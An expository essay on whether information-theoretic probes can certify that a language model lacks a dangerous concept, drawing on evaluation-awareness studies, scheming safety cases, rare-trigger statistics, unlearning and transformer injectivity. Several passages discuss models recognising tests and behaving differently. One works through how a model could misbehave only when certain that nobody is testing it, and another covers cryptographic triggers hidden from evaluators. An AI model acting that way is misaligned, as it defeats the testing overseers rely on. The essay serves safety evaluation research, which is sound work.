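# Can information-theoretic probes certify that a model lacks a dangerous concept?

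## What a claim of absence says

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network, such as a language model, holds while it works. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector, often of several thousand numbers, called the activation or hidden state. A researcher collects activations for many inputs and labels each input for a concept, for example yes if the text contains a lie and no if it does not. The researcher then trains a much smaller model, the probe, to predict the label from the activation, while keeping the language model fixed. If the probe predicts well on inputs it was not trained on, the activations must contain information about the label.

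Most probing studies look for concepts that a model represents, but people who work on AI safety sometimes want evidence that a model has no representation of a concept, such as deceiving someone or being under test. Mutual information seems well suited to this because it is zero exactly when activations and labels are statistically independent. Whether a low estimate can certify absence depends first on what someone means by absence.

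### Is this prompt a test?

One example of a label is "this prompt is a test", which is yes for prompts from a benchmark and no for prompts from ordinary users, with equal numbers of each. A model that can tell the two apart might behave well when tested and differently elsewhere. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in six open-weight models. They wrote sixteen pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair presented as coming from a real user and the other from an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference between the two activations at the last token. That average is a direction in activation space, and the probe's score for a new prompt is how far the prompt's activation extends along it. They then scored 100 real conversations and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark,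 and repeated this with ten different samples.

The usual measure of such a probe is the AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. Heidari and colleagues got more than 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models. At several other layers the AUROC dropped below 0.5, which is not a sign of absence either, because a probe that ranks 70% of pairs incorrectly will rank 70% correctly if its sign is flipped.

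A probe with a high AUROC may be detecting prompt length instead of the intended concept, since benchmark prompts may be longer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) therefore compares its probes with classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions at the same layer. Such checks guard against wrongly concluding that a model represents a concept, but they don't help show that a concept is absent.

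### Who needs the claim

The demand comes largely from safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965. AI developers have since taken up the idea, though OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes them as a goal that current practice does not yet meet.

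*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. It writes the probability of disaster as the product of three factors: the chance that the model can scheme, the chance that it will if it can, and the chance that the result is unacceptable if it does. Someone who argues that the first factor is small is claiming that the model lacks a capacity, such as situational awareness, which is its grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in. Arguing that the second factor is small means claiming that the model lacks a disposition, and Balesni and colleagues thought the science too young for that to be a core argument.

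Developers have since made both kinds of claim. Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. It argues that such harm would require both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that the model lacks at least one of these. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. This limitation is a large part of the reason for looking at activations, because a model that recognises a test can pass it by behaving differently than it would elsewhere, which makes its behaviour under test weak evidence about its behaviour in other settings.

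A model may be unsafe even if a claim of absence is true. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines with no stealth involved. It also finds that the literature DeepMind cites supports the claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but does not establish that a basic level of it is the threshold for severe harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out a similar inability argument for a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5 and expects any future version to drop that argument.

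Feakins and colleagues' more basic complaint is that AI safety cases tend to present a system as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it, and that no other safety-critical industry would accept that reasoning. A probe that finds nothing is this kind of evidence. Its strength depends on what the developer wants to conclude from it.

### Four different absences

People use "the model lacks the concept" for at least four claims:

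1. The activations carry no information about the label.
2. No probe of a stated kind can read the label from the activations.
3. The model does not use the information.
4. The model could not acquire the concept.

If the activations carry no information about the label, then no probe can beat guessing, and the later layers cannot use the label insofar as they work from those activations alone. But the failure of some probes does not prove that the information is absent. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so even if every linear probe fails, the label may still be there in a form that needs more computation to extract. The rest of the language model can do much more computation than a linear probe. (V-information, a variant of mutual information, measures how much information a stated family of probes can extract.) The choice of tokens matters just as much.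 In the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, Heidari and colleagues' probe at the last token did well in the earliest layers and then stayed around chance. When they averaged the score over all tokens, the middle layers did separate tests from ordinary prompts. Anyone who had looked only at the last token in those layers could have wrongly reported that the distinction was absent.

Prediction alone cannot show whether the model uses the information, because that is a question about cause and effect. Heidari and colleagues had another model grade 3,000 outputs from each of the six models for stated awareness of being under evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0. But when they added the probe's direction to the activations during generation, a technique called steering, the average grade rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points, depending on the model.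 So the direction can influence what these models write. Steering is crude, though. It can shift an activation by as much as the average activation's length, and strong shifts made some models return empty or degenerate text. The result counts against the claim that this direction has no effect on the output, but it does not show how much the model relies on the direction without steering.

Published measurements do not always distinguish these claims. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the scale that Anthropic used in audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. A score of 1 means that a state is "absent from the readouts", 2 to 5 means that the evidence is weak or that the state is present without any link to what the model does, and 6 or more means that the readouts connect it to a concrete choice. On evaluation awareness, 43% of the audit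 transcripts scored 6 or more. The other 57% could be transcripts that showed no sign of the state, transcripts where it was present but not linked to the model's behavior, or any mixture, and the difference matters for a safety case. "Absent from the readouts" is at least careful wording, since it means only that certain instruments did not show the state.

A model that lacks a concept now could still acquire it later. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) says that an inability argument must also address gains after deployment from tools, further training or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act over many steps). The Olmo models, whose developers release checkpoints from several stages of training, show how quickly a model can change. Heidari and colleagues gave a nonzero grade for stated awareness to 0.9% of outputs from the 32-billion-parameter base model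 and to 6.1% from the final reasoning version. The probe's AUROC also rose after the first stage of further training. The reviewers of DeepMind's case add that situational awareness makes a product more useful, so the developer is working to create what the argument requires the model to lack.

### Entropy and mutual information

Only the claim that the activations carry no information is a claim about mutual information as such. Write $Y$ for the label and $X$ for the activation. The uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation is its entropy,

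$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

For a balanced yes-or-no label this is $\log 2$, which is 1 bit with logarithms to base 2 and about 0.693 nats with natural logarithms. Once the activation $x$ is known, the probabilities change to $p(y \mid x)$, and some uncertainty usually remains. Its average over all activations is the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$. Mutual information is the difference,

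$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. It cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed $H(Y)$, so in the test example it lies between 0 and 1 bit.

The trouble is that nobody knows $p(y \mid x)$. Activations have thousands of dimensions and the same one hardly ever turns up twice, so counting labels for each activation is hopeless. A probe offers a substitute. Given an activation, it outputs its own probabilities $q(y \mid x)$, and its cross-entropy is the average penalty it pays for them on the true labels:

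$$H_q(Y \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(Y \mid X)\right].$$

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use this to tie probing to mutual information. Start from the identity

$$-\log q(y \mid x) = -\log p(y \mid x) + \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

and average both sides over the true distribution of activations and labels. The left side becomes the cross-entropy. The first term on the right becomes $H(Y \mid X)$. The last term becomes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones:

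$$H_q(Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_X\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid X)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid X)\big)\right].$$

The divergence is never negative. (The logarithm is concave, so the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $p$ is at most the logarithm of the average of $q/p$, and that average is at most 1.) The cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as the conditional entropy, and subtracting both from $H(Y)$ gives

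$$I(X;Y) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid X).$$

If a probe predicts a balanced binary label with a cross-entropy of 0.60 nats, the activations carry at least 0.693 − 0.60 = 0.093 nats of information about the label.

In practice a researcher estimates the cross-entropy from a sample that must be held out from the probe's training. A probe can memorise its training labels and reach a cross-entropy near zero on them, and the inequality would then appear to prove information that does not exist. A held-out average also varies from sample to sample, and confidence bounds account for this. A lower confidence bound is a number computed from the sample that lies below the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%, and an upper confidence bound is one that lies above it with a stated probability.

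Suppose the probe never gives either answer a probability below 5%, so every penalty is between about 0.05 and 3.00 nats, and the average penalty over 10,000 independent held-out prompts is 0.60 nats. Hoeffding's inequality is a standard limit on how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. By this inequality, the true cross-entropy is below 0.636 nats with 95% confidence, so the mutual information is above 0.057 nats with the same confidence. This certificate of presence is sound regardless of how the activations are distributed or how badly the probe fits.

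The same inequality is useless for showing absence. If a probe's cross-entropy is 0.693 nats, the inequality shows only that mutual information is at least zero, which is always true. The activations may carry no information about the label, or they may determine it completely while the probe is too simple, or had too few training examples, to predict it. Telling these cases apart requires the size of the divergence term, which depends on the unknown $p(y \mid x)$. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski write in *Probing Graph Representations* (2023) that low performance means the property is either not present or not usable.

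*Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) estimated how much information each layer of a speech model retains about which word a speaker said. It used a linear probe on each layer and, for comparison, retrained the layers above it to do the same job. The linear probe always gave the lower estimate. All such estimates are lower bounds on the true value, so a worse probe can only underestimate it.

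Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find. That is good advice for someone looking for a concept. A better probe raises the floor under the mutual information, but however many probes fail, the ceiling stays where it was, at the label's own entropy of 1 bit. Someone who claims absence needs an upper confidence bound, and one low enough to matter. (An equivalence test, whose starting assumption is that the effect is large, applies the same discipline to a single probe's score.)

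### What a small number can hide

Even if someone established that the mutual information is only about 0.01 bits out of a possible 1, two quite different models could produce that figure.

In one, every activation contains a faint hint. The best anyone can extract is a yes or no that is right 55% of the time, equally often for tests and for ordinary prompts. The remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.55\log_2 0.55 - 0.45\log_2 0.45 \approx 0.993 \text{ bits},$$

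so the mutual information is about 0.007 bits. In the other, the activations reveal the label completely on 1% of inputs, half of them tests, and contain nothing about it on the remaining 99%. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 bits, and the mutual information is 0.01 bits. The best possible accuracy in this second model is only 50.5%, and the best AUROC about 0.51. By either of those measures it looks more innocent than the first.

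Suppose the model would misbehave if it could be sure that nobody was testing it. If it acted whenever the faint hint pointed to ordinary use, it would be in a test 45% of the time, and testers would soon catch it. If the label were instead revealed on 1% of inputs, it could act only when the label showed ordinary use, and it would never misbehave in front of a tester. Out of a million prompts, half of them tests, it could identify about 5,000 ordinary prompts with certainty.

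Accuracy also does not determine the amount of information, and Choi and colleagues prove a more general form of this result. If the best accuracy any predictor could reach on a balanced label is 55%, the mutual information can be as low as 0.007 bits, when the activations give an equally weak hint on every input, or as high as 0.1 bits, when they reveal the label on a tenth of inputs and give no information about it on the rest.

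Mutual information may also be low because one variable hardly varies, since it cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. Heidari and colleagues report mutual information below 0.04 nats between the probe's score and the grade for stated awareness. Neither variable is the test label, so this figure is no evidence that the activations lack the label. Almost all the grades were 0, and their published frequencies across individual outputs give an entropy of about 0.24 nats for the larger Olmo model and 0.014 nats for Nemotron. For Nemotron, mutual information would therefore have been below 0.04 nats even if the score had matched the grade perfectly. A balanced binary label avoids this problem because its entropy is 1 bit.

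With a balanced label, a ceiling on mutual information gives guarantees. If the activations fully reveal the label on some share of inputs, the mutual information in bits is at least that share. A ceiling of 0.01 bits therefore rules out full disclosure on more than 1% of inputs, and it limits any predictor to about 56% accuracy. Whether that is good enough depends on how many revealing inputs the developer can tolerate. A developer who can accept at most a hundred in a million needs a ceiling of 0.0001 bits.

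## Choosing the inputs and activations the claim covers

Any mutual information figure, including a ceiling of 0.0001 bits, applies only to one distribution of inputs and one set of activations. The same model could have a very different value on other prompts, or at another layer or token. Anyone certifying that a concept is absent has to choose both the inputs and the activations, and either choice can lead them to miss a concept the model has.

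### Inputs that nobody sampled

Suppose a developer draws 100,000 conversations at random from ordinary use, checks each one for signs that the model is deceiving the user, and finds none. Deception could still be fairly common. If it occurs in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance that $n$ independent draws all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. The developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $p$ for which that chance is below 5%. The boundary lies at

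$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who hear of operations with a complication rate of zero. For 100,000 conversations with no deception, the upper limit is 3 in 100,000, or 30 deceptive conversations a day if people use the model a million times a day. Lowering the limit to one a day would take three million clean conversations.

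The rule also assumes that the check recognises the concept whenever it occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from zero events. If the developer's check catches only half of all deceptive conversations, the chance of finding none is $(1-p/2)^n$, and the limit doubles to 6 in 100,000. Applied strictly, the rule can reject most claims of absence. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* (2026) looked for RNA features that occur in liver tumours but never in matched normal tissue, and the rule cut the candidates with well-supported absence from 981 to 8.

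Rarity also limits mutual information, which cannot exceed the label's entropy. A label that is yes in 3 of 100,000 cases has an entropy of only about 0.0005 bits. A balanced set of prompts written to elicit the concept avoids this problem, but the estimate then applies only to those prompts, and somebody has to know how to elicit the concept.

The other option is to get closer to real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take conversations that OpenAI's users had with an earlier model and let the new model write the next response. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that this cannot reliably find behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, which at a million messages a day could still mean five a day. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a behaviour with rate $\epsilon$ is missing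 from $m$ evaluation samples and then turns up at least once in $N$ uses:

$$e^{-m\epsilon}\left(1-e^{-N\epsilon}\right).$$

For a one-in-a-million behaviour, 100,000 samples and a million uses, that is about 57%.

### Triggers and adversaries

This arithmetic holds only if deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the evaluation inputs. An attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a billion makes the model misbehave, a random sample of 100,000 will miss it 99.99% of the time, but an attacker who finds it can send it a thousand times a day.

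The assumption can fail even without an attacker. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads and then sold in a snowy region. He treats such conditions as a trigger that is rare in evaluation and common in deployment. An evaluator who samples inputs at random needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of hitting a one-in-a-thousand trigger. Srivastava proves that if the expected number of hits is small, no method of analysing the outputs can reliably estimate the risk in deployment. A deliberate trigger can be much harder to hit. In his extreme case, the trigger is a mathematical relation between two parts of the input. Someone with a secret key can produce it at will, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, an evaluator without the key has practically no chance of finding it.

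Srivastava offers probing as a way around this, since a probe reads the model's internals directly. But his sample-size formula assumes inputs from deployment and a probe with known error rates on triggered and untriggered inputs, and a developer who has never seen the trigger cannot measure those rates. A more basic problem is that even a perfect probe would find nothing in a sample without the trigger. If the model computes an internal flag for whether the trigger is present, that flag is "no" on every input in the sample.

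Rare behaviour can also be reached by methods other than plain sampling. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often twelve models produce extremely long responses, and how often ten of them fall into repetition, in some cases with as few as 200 queries. Their method finds prompts with somewhat bad responses, searches near those for worse ones, and multiplies the conditional probabilities of each step. A one-in-a-million event could then be estimated as six successive one-in-ten events. The estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say that they don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead steers the model towards harmful outputs, samples from the steered version and corrects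 the estimate for the steering. Both approaches need a guide, either a graded measure of severity or a direction to steer in. If the only measure is a probe's score and the probe can't read the concept, the score can't guide the search.

### Two sites that each reveal nothing

Most probing studies train a separate probe at each site, meaning each combination of a layer and a token position. Even if none of these probes detects the concept, the model may still contain it.

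Suppose each message contains a code word and a yes-or-no report. The code word means either "take the report literally" or "reverse it". The code word and the report are independent, and each takes its two values equally often. Let $X_1$ be 1 if the code word means "reverse", let $X_2$ be 1 if the report is yes, and let the label $Y$ be 1 if the true answer is yes. Then $Y$ is the exclusive-or of $X_1$ and $X_2$, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

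| Code word $X_1$ | Report $X_2$ | True answer $Y$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Suppose that in an early layer the activation at each token holds only that token's own value. Someone who knows $X_1$ still finds $Y$ equal to 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the same goes for $X_2$. Together they determine $Y$ completely:

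$$I(X_1;Y) = I(X_2;Y) = 0, \qquad I(X_1,X_2;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_1,X_2) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

A probe that reads only one site would find nothing, however powerful it is and however many examples it has. A linear probe that reads both sites also fails, because the average of $X_1$ is one half whether the true answer is yes or no, and so is the average of $X_2$. If it is trained on cross-entropy, it does best by predicting 50% every time. Only a probe that can combine the two values non-linearly will find the bit.

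The example is artificial, and a model that acts on the answer has to combine the two parts somewhere. If its next word correlates with the label, then so does the activation from which it computes that word, and a good enough probe there could find the label. Probes are most likely to miss a concept that the model holds in pieces and has not yet acted on. Checking every pair of sites would not solve this. A model with 40 layers and a 1,000-token prompt has 40,000 sites and about 800 million pairs, and a label can also be split across three sites so that the three together determine it but no pair carries any information about it.

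A single estimate for all the sites together covers every combination, because adding activations can never lower the true mutual information. But the combined activations have many dimensions. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, one layer of that prompt already has about four million, usually far more than the number of labelled prompts.

### Distinctions that a probe merges

Even at the right sites, a probe's output usually contains less information than the activation does. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, builds a general theory of evaluation on this kind of loss. In the theory, each agent has a partition that divides the possible inputs into cells, each holding inputs the agent cannot tell apart. The central axiom is that an agent's behaviour depends on the input only through what the agent perceives, so the agent must respond the same way to every input in a cell.

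In Mahran's worked example, a judge grades solutions to a problem but reads only the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. The reasoning may be valid or flawed, so there are twenty possible solutions, which the judge's partition groups into ten cells of two. A model that can detect flawed reasoning could hide this from the judge by responding as if it had only the digit. A model that misreads 8 as 3 cannot hide its error, because it must give the same reply to two solutions that the judge can tell apart, and thorough testing will expose it. Behavioural tests can therefore prove that a model draws a distinction, but they can prove that it lacks one only if the model cooperates.

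A corollary extends this to probes and does not require the model to hide anything. If $a$ and $b$ are the activations on two inputs and a probe $p$ gives $p(a) \neq p(b)$, then the activations differ and the model separates the inputs. If $p(a) = p(b)$, the activations may still differ when the probe maps different activations that the model can produce to the same output. A null reading therefore proves absence only if the probe preserves all the information in the representation it reads, and only for that representation. The theory assumes that the same input, including any random seed, always leads to the same response, and that an agent either separates two inputs or does not. Mahran leaves graded and noisy perception open.

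Mathematically, the corollary does little more than define a lossy probe. Every function gives the same output for the same input, and a lossy one also gives the same output for some different inputs. Mahran's condition usefully adds that the probe only has to distinguish between activations the model can produce.

In practice, "loses nothing" is a strange standard, because a linear probe that outputs a raw score can easily meet it. For any finite set of distinct activations, almost every choice of the probe's weights gives each activation its own score, apart from rounding. The probe then merges no activations, so it meets Mahran's condition on those inputs. Its scores keep all the information about the label, but they may be so scrambled that the scores for tests and ordinary prompts overlap completely. People usually call this overlap a null result, and we can conclude little about it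 from the theory. If the developer turns the score into a yes or no, the probe merges nearly everything and the corollary applies, but it doesn't quantify the lost information. The quantitative version is the inequality $I(p(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$, which again gives a lower bound on what the activations contain.

### Encoded and used

Finding a concept with a probe does not show that the model uses it. As Truong (2026) recounts in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Elazar and colleagues tested this in 2021 by removing a property from a model's activations and measuring the change in behaviour. They concluded that a probe's accuracy does not track how much the property matters to the task.

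In his own study, Truong looks at a related gap between having information and being able to use it. He trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97 and saved checkpoints during training. He then continued training from each checkpoint in pairs of runs, one with weight decay (a pressure towards small weights) temporarily tripled and one without, and compared their test losses 500 steps later. The effect of the tripling was a stable property of the checkpoint, with differences between checkpoints making up 93% of the variance and differences between repeats making up the rest.

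Truong then computed fifteen descriptors of each checkpoint from its weights, its representations and the state of its optimiser. After he removed everything that weight norm and loss could predict, the descriptors still predicted how checkpoints within a run would differ in their response, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.46 on runs held out from fitting. Picking a partner for each checkpoint from a different run that would respond in the same way was harder. Adding the descriptors to norm and loss cut the average mismatch by 16.1%, but a placebo test showed that this is weak evidence that the descriptors help with matching. Truong kept the part of each descriptor that norm and loss predict and shuffled the remainder between runs, and the improvement was at least as large in 30 of 100 shuffles.

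This is only indirect evidence about what a model uses. The experiment measures use by a researcher's matching procedure, and it doesn't show that the network ignores information it encodes. The networks are also tiny, and Truong found the descriptor results on data that had helped shape the analysis.

Truong's check on the null result is more directly relevant to claims of absence. He added an artificial signal of known strength to the descriptors and reran everything. The matching test detected the signal reliably at a strength of 0.71, but the real descriptors measured only 0.09 on the same scale. The test could easily have missed a real signal that was nearly eight times weaker than the one it reliably detected. Truong published both numbers, so readers can see how strong a signal his null result fails to rule out.

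### Activations and weights

Activations exist only while the model processes an input. The weights, the numbers that training adjusts and the model uses to compute its activations, persist between inputs and can hold a concept that no sampled activation shows. For example, they can encode a response to a trigger that does not appear in any sampled input.

Developers use unlearning to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned language models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that excludes it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites similar earlier findings as a sign that current methods suppress a model's outputs but leave the knowledge in place.

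Nobody can tell whether a large model lacks a concept just by looking at its weights. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks trained on logical formulas, where each clause stands for a concept and the weights that encode it are readable. They applied three unlearning methods to networks that could recognise a clause. Two methods left the clause's weights almost unchanged, and later training on unrelated clauses often restored recognition. The third method trained a second network to imitate the first on data without the clause, which produced weights almost unrelated to the originals. Recognition did not return even when this second network was trained further on the full original data, and returned only when the further training used examples of the clause alone.

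A network never trained on a clause can also learn it from examples, so relearning is evidence of leftover knowledge only when compared with how such a network learns. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies models of databases of linked facts, compares relearning with the results of giving a retrained model the same further training. Even with this comparison, failure to relearn under the particular training tried is another null result.

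The experiment by Kodama and colleagues shows why a claim about activations should name the exact version of the model. If the developer fine-tunes the model afterwards, someone has to repeat the measurement, and once the weights are public, anyone can produce a version the developer has never tested. The experiment does not show that activations can lack a concept that the weights retain, because Kodama and colleagues judged removal by the networks' outputs.

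## Whether activations can lack the information at all

For most concepts, the mutual information between the label and the activations cannot be zero for a given model version, set of inputs and choice of activations. A language model computes its activations from the prompt, so if different prompts always produce different activations, the activations contain all the information about the label that the prompt contains. It is therefore worth checking whether zero is possible before estimating the mutual information.

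### What processing can lose

Write $S$ for the prompt and $X = f(S)$ for the activation that the model computes from it. There are two ways to split up what the prompt and the activation together reveal about the label $Y$:

$$I(S,X;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(X;Y \mid S) = I(X;Y) + I(S;Y \mid X).$$

The term $I(X;Y \mid S)$ is what the activation adds for someone who already has the prompt. That person could run the model and compute the activation, so it adds nothing and the term is zero. (This assumes fixed weights and no randomness inside the computation.) Rearranging gives

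$$I(X;Y) = I(S;Y) - I(S;Y \mid X) \le I(S;Y).$$

By the data processing inequality, no computation on the prompt $S$ can create information about the label $Y$. The loss from computing the activation $X = f(S)$ is $I(S;Y \mid X)$, the information about the label that someone who has the activation would still gain from the prompt. If $f$ is one-to-one (injective), the activation identifies the prompt, so the loss is zero and $I(X;Y) = I(S;Y)$. This holds even if no one can invert $f$ in practice, because mutual information doesn't depend on how much computation is needed to extract it.

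Pimentel and colleagues made this argument in 2020 about BERT, a language model that computes a vector for each word in its context. They assumed that no two words in context share a vector. They considered this a mild assumption because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, and even vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian would never coincide. If so, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. They concluded that if probing means estimating mutual information, looking for syntax in these vectors is "nonsensical", because the answer is known in advance. We could learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. They urged researchers to define rigorously how easy the information is to extract.

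Their experiments show how far an estimate can fall short of the true value. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. If BERT's vector identifies the word, it must contain at least as much information about the part of speech as fastText's vector. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the estimate was higher for fastText. For Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about the part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText, even though they had trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. Sampling error aside, the BERT probe must have missed at least 0.13 bits of information.

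### Different prompts, different activations

Counting sentences and vectors does not prove that BERT's vectors are unique, because a trained network does not assign vectors at random. Some parts of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, give different inputs the same output. Layer normalisation, for example, does this by rescaling vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that typical language models are therefore not invertible on arbitrary continuous inputs. But prompts are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the only question is whether two of those sequences produce the same vector.

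Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that almost surely none do. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, in which each position sees only the tokens up to that point. It has a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and a learned vector for each position.
- Its components are real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes them around every point. The activation functions in all 18 models that they surveyed qualify.
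- The initial weights are random, from a distribution with a density, and training consists of finitely many gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Then, with probability one, any two different prompts have different final-layer activations at the last token.

The proof takes two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights $\theta$:

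$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2.$$

This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of volume zero. Finding one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off all the layers, so that the activation is just the last token's vector plus its position's vector. If the prompts differ only earlier, they make one attention head attend almost entirely to the first difference and copy it to the end. Random weights therefore make any given pair of prompts collide with probability zero, and since there are only finitely many pairs, the probability that at least one pair collides is also zero.

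With probability one, training does not steer the weights into a collision, because the trained weights still have a density. A gradient step moves $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the step size. Outside a set of volume zero, this map can stretch or bend a region of weight space but cannot flatten it to zero volume.

Real training breaks some of these assumptions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to individual layers and to smooth optimisers such as Adam, but does not cover clipping or low-precision updates, both of which are common. The theorem also guarantees only that activations differ, not by how much.

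Tests on trained models supply some of the missing evidence. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text and compared the last-token activations of every pair, about 5 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions in any model, where a collision meant two activations less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. In another test, they put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. The next word was "dog" every time, but the activations all differed, so they still contained information about text that had no bearing on the next word.

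### Reading the prompt back

Nikolaou and colleagues also recover prompts from activations. Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses the activations at every position in one layer and recovers the tokens from left to right. For each position, it runs the model on the tokens recovered so far plus a candidate for the next one, and keeps the candidate that reproduces the observed activation. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Recovering a prompt from the last token's activation alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

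Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2. For each position, they optimised a continuous vector until the model's activation came close to the target, then chose a token near that vector. On ten-token web prompts, the fastest setting recovered 35% of prompts exactly, the standard setting 66.9%, and the most thorough one 97.5%. On Wikipedia, the fastest setting recovered only 10%. SIPIT recovered 100% of the web prompts on which they compared the two methods.

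The low rates come from the search, since the activations were equally informative in every setting. An attacker can detect a failed inversion by running the model on the recovered text and seeing that the activations don't match, but there is no such check for a probe that finds nothing.

### A full bit for any concept

For the label "this prompt is a test", suppose that no text appears both in the benchmark and among the ordinary prompts. The prompt then determines the label, so $H(Y \mid S) = 0$. With injective activations,

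$$I(X;Y) = I(S;Y) = H(Y) = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

If a share $q$ of the prompts are texts equally likely to come from either source, the mutual information is $1-q$ bits. It cannot be as low as 0.01 bits, let alone 0.0001, unless nearly all the texts are ambiguous in this way. A procedure that reports a ceiling that low for these activations has either made an error or measured something other than mutual information.

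The same holds for any label that the prompt determines, such as "this prompt asks about nerve agents" or "this prompt has an even number of vowels". It also holds for an untrained network, because the theorem covers random initial weights. Such a network produces gibberish, but its activations contain the full bit about whether the prompt is a test. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a model that recognises tests from one that recognises nothing, so it is a poor definition of having a concept.

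### Labels that the prompt leaves open

Other labels depend on chance as well as on the prompt, such as "the answer will be deceptive" before the model has sampled its answer. The activation at the end of the prompt is still a function of the prompt alone, so $I(X;Y) = I(S;Y)$ still holds, but this mutual information can now be less than $H(Y)$.

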